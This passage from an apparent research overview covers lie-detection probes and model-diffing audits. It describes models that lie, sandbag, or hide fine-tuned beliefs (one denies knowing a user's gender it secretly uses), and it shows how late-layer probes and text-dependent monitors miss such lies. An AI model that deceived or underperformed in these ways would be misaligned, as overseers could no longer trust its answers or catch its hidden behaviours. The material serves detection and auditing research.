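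In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple statements also worked on multiple-choice questions and summaries, and could filter out false answers that a model had generated. The model had sampled all the candidate answers itself, so they were probably all fairly likely, which suggests that the probes add something to likelihood. But the correct answers could still have been the most likely.

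Another confound is what the model is about to write. In honest training examples, the correct answer is also the model's next output, so a probe could learn to detect either. The two differ only when the model lies. In experiments reported in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained on honest examples still detected the correct answer in the middle layers of a lying model, but their readings reversed in later layers. A monitor that used a late layer would classify the lie as true. The paper recommends varying which symbol stands for the correct answer, so that a probe can't succeed by predicting the model's next token.

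A probe may also depend on giveaway words. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* removed text that revealed a behavior, such as the system prompt or the model's reasoning, and found that the AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. For sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), the AUC was 0.89 with such text and 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it.

### Scripted lies and the model's own

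Researchers can also train a detector on examples of lying instead of true and false statements. The quickest source is a ready-made set of honest and dishonest responses written by people or other models. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* notes that earlier probe research generally tested human-written text. Such text is off-policy, and because a model's entropy and activations differ between its own writing and other text, a detector trained on prewritten lies might miss lies the model generates itself.

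In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested a lie detector in a setting where its errors affect training. Preference learning trains a model on pairs of responses, one of which a reviewer preferred. In their simulation, a probe flags suspicious responses for a careful reviewer who favors the truth. A cheaper reviewer handles the rest and tends to prefer lies that the probe missed.

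In the standard version, both the probe and the preference training used ready-made responses. For the alternative, the researchers prompted the model that they were going to train to write an honest and a deceptive response to the same question, and kept the pairs that another model verified. They tried the ready-made and the model-written data in every combination:

| Data for training the probe | Data for preference learning | False positives among honest responses |
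|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | Ready-made | Lowest at 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Ready-made | Model-written | Highest; over half at 8 billion parameters when the probe had to catch nearly all lies |
| Model-written | Ready-made | Much worse at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion |
| Model-written | Model-written | Low at 70 billion parameters, unless the probe had to catch more than 90% of lies |

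Matching the two kinds of data mattered more than using the model's own writing. The choice of data had little effect on how often the larger model deceived undetected after training. The smaller model deceived undetected more often when trained on model-written responses, whichever data the probe had learned from.

The experiment measures the effect of changing the source of the responses, not the effect of likelihood. The ready-made responses were also shorter and followed instructions better, which Hollinsworth and colleagues think gave the probe a cleaner signal. And the model-written lies aren't fully on-policy, because a prompt told the model to lie. Lies that a model produces without being prompted to lie might differ from both kinds of response.

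Cooney and colleagues found a large gap between lies that come from a prompt and lies that come from training. They fine-tuned Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. One of these models used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence into French but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. Its written reasoning referred to the belief in both cases, which is fairly good evidence that the denial was a lie and not just a learned response.

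One of the detectors tested uses the likelihood of answers to follow-up questions, rather than the likelihood of the lie itself. After the suspicious response, it puts 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the model and records how much more probable "yes" is than "no" for each. A classifier then looks for patterns associated with lying. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the trained models. The accuracy of an activation probe trained on contrasting honest and deceptive prompts also fell, from 0.85 to 0.52.

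A probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" did better, at 0.65. A model that judged the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Training on the model's own lies doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hopkins and colleagues collected lies that models told under various pressures and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect them. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability transferred well to another, which suggests it learned what such claims look like rather than what lies have in common.

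### What training changed

An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning gave a model a hidden habit can compare it with its base model, looking for output to which the base model assigns low probability. But like any reference score, this comparison can flag text memorized from the fine-tuning data as well as new behavior.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' predictions on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. With their recommended settings, the steps are:

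1. Run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's raw score for every token in the vocabulary from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position.
3. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and show the auditor the 100 most frequent.

The difference in raw scores equals the difference in log-probabilities plus a number that is the same for every token at that position. Step 2 therefore ranks the possible next tokens in the same order as a reference score would. Because the method covers the whole vocabulary, it can detect changes that almost never show up in the output. If fine-tuning raises the probability of "chocolate" from one in ten million to one in 100,000, its log-probability rises by 4.6, but the model will still hardly ever write the word there.

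One test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. Reward models score a language model's answers during training. One of the beliefs was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. The tokens that Diff Mining found related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, and included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language mentioned in another belief) and "atomic".

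In a separate set of tests, a GPT-5 agent that could question both models guessed the subject of the fine-tuning better with the token list than without it. The list still helped even when two-thirds of the fine-tuning data was ordinary text.

These tests measure which tokens became more likely. Any change in the model's behavior is inferred from that, and the inference needs checking. Kocher and colleagues examined a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents with false claims about cake baking and code comments, using a method that groups tokens whose likelihoods rise together. One group contained baking terms and another contained programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL" and "PLICATION". These fragments came from the headings of the training documents, so they reflected remembered text rather than a habit that would worry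 an auditor.

The token "chocolate" is similarly ambiguous. It could reflect a tendency to add chocolate to recipes, or only documents that discussed chocolate. It also doesn't show whether the model learned to favor chocolate or avoid it. The researchers could match the token to a belief because they had the list of 52 beliefs, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that existing comparisons with a base model fail to isolate the unusual behaviors that auditors want to find. It proposes two alternatives, one of which compares the models' parameters. This method worked much better than earlier ones on models that had learned a behavior from synthetic documents, but only slightly better on models that had learned from example conversations, possibly because documents about a behavior leave a clearer trace of their subject than examples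 of the behavior do. The two kinds of training may also differ in other ways.

An auditor who finds "chocolate" on the list can next ask both models for many recipes, including ones where chocolate would be absurd, and count how often each adds it. If only the fine-tuned model adds chocolate to dishes such as fish soup, the behavior is real, whatever the training documents looked like. If both models add chocolate equally often, the auditor can give them the openings of plausible training documents about reward models and chocolate. If only the fine-tuned model continues the text in detail, that would suggest it remembers training material, though it could still have a behavior that appears only in an untested situation.

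Someone who can repeat the fine-tuning could also train another copy of the model on documents claiming that reward models dislike chocolate. If "chocolate" rises just as much, the rise reflects the subject of the documents rather than the preference they taught.
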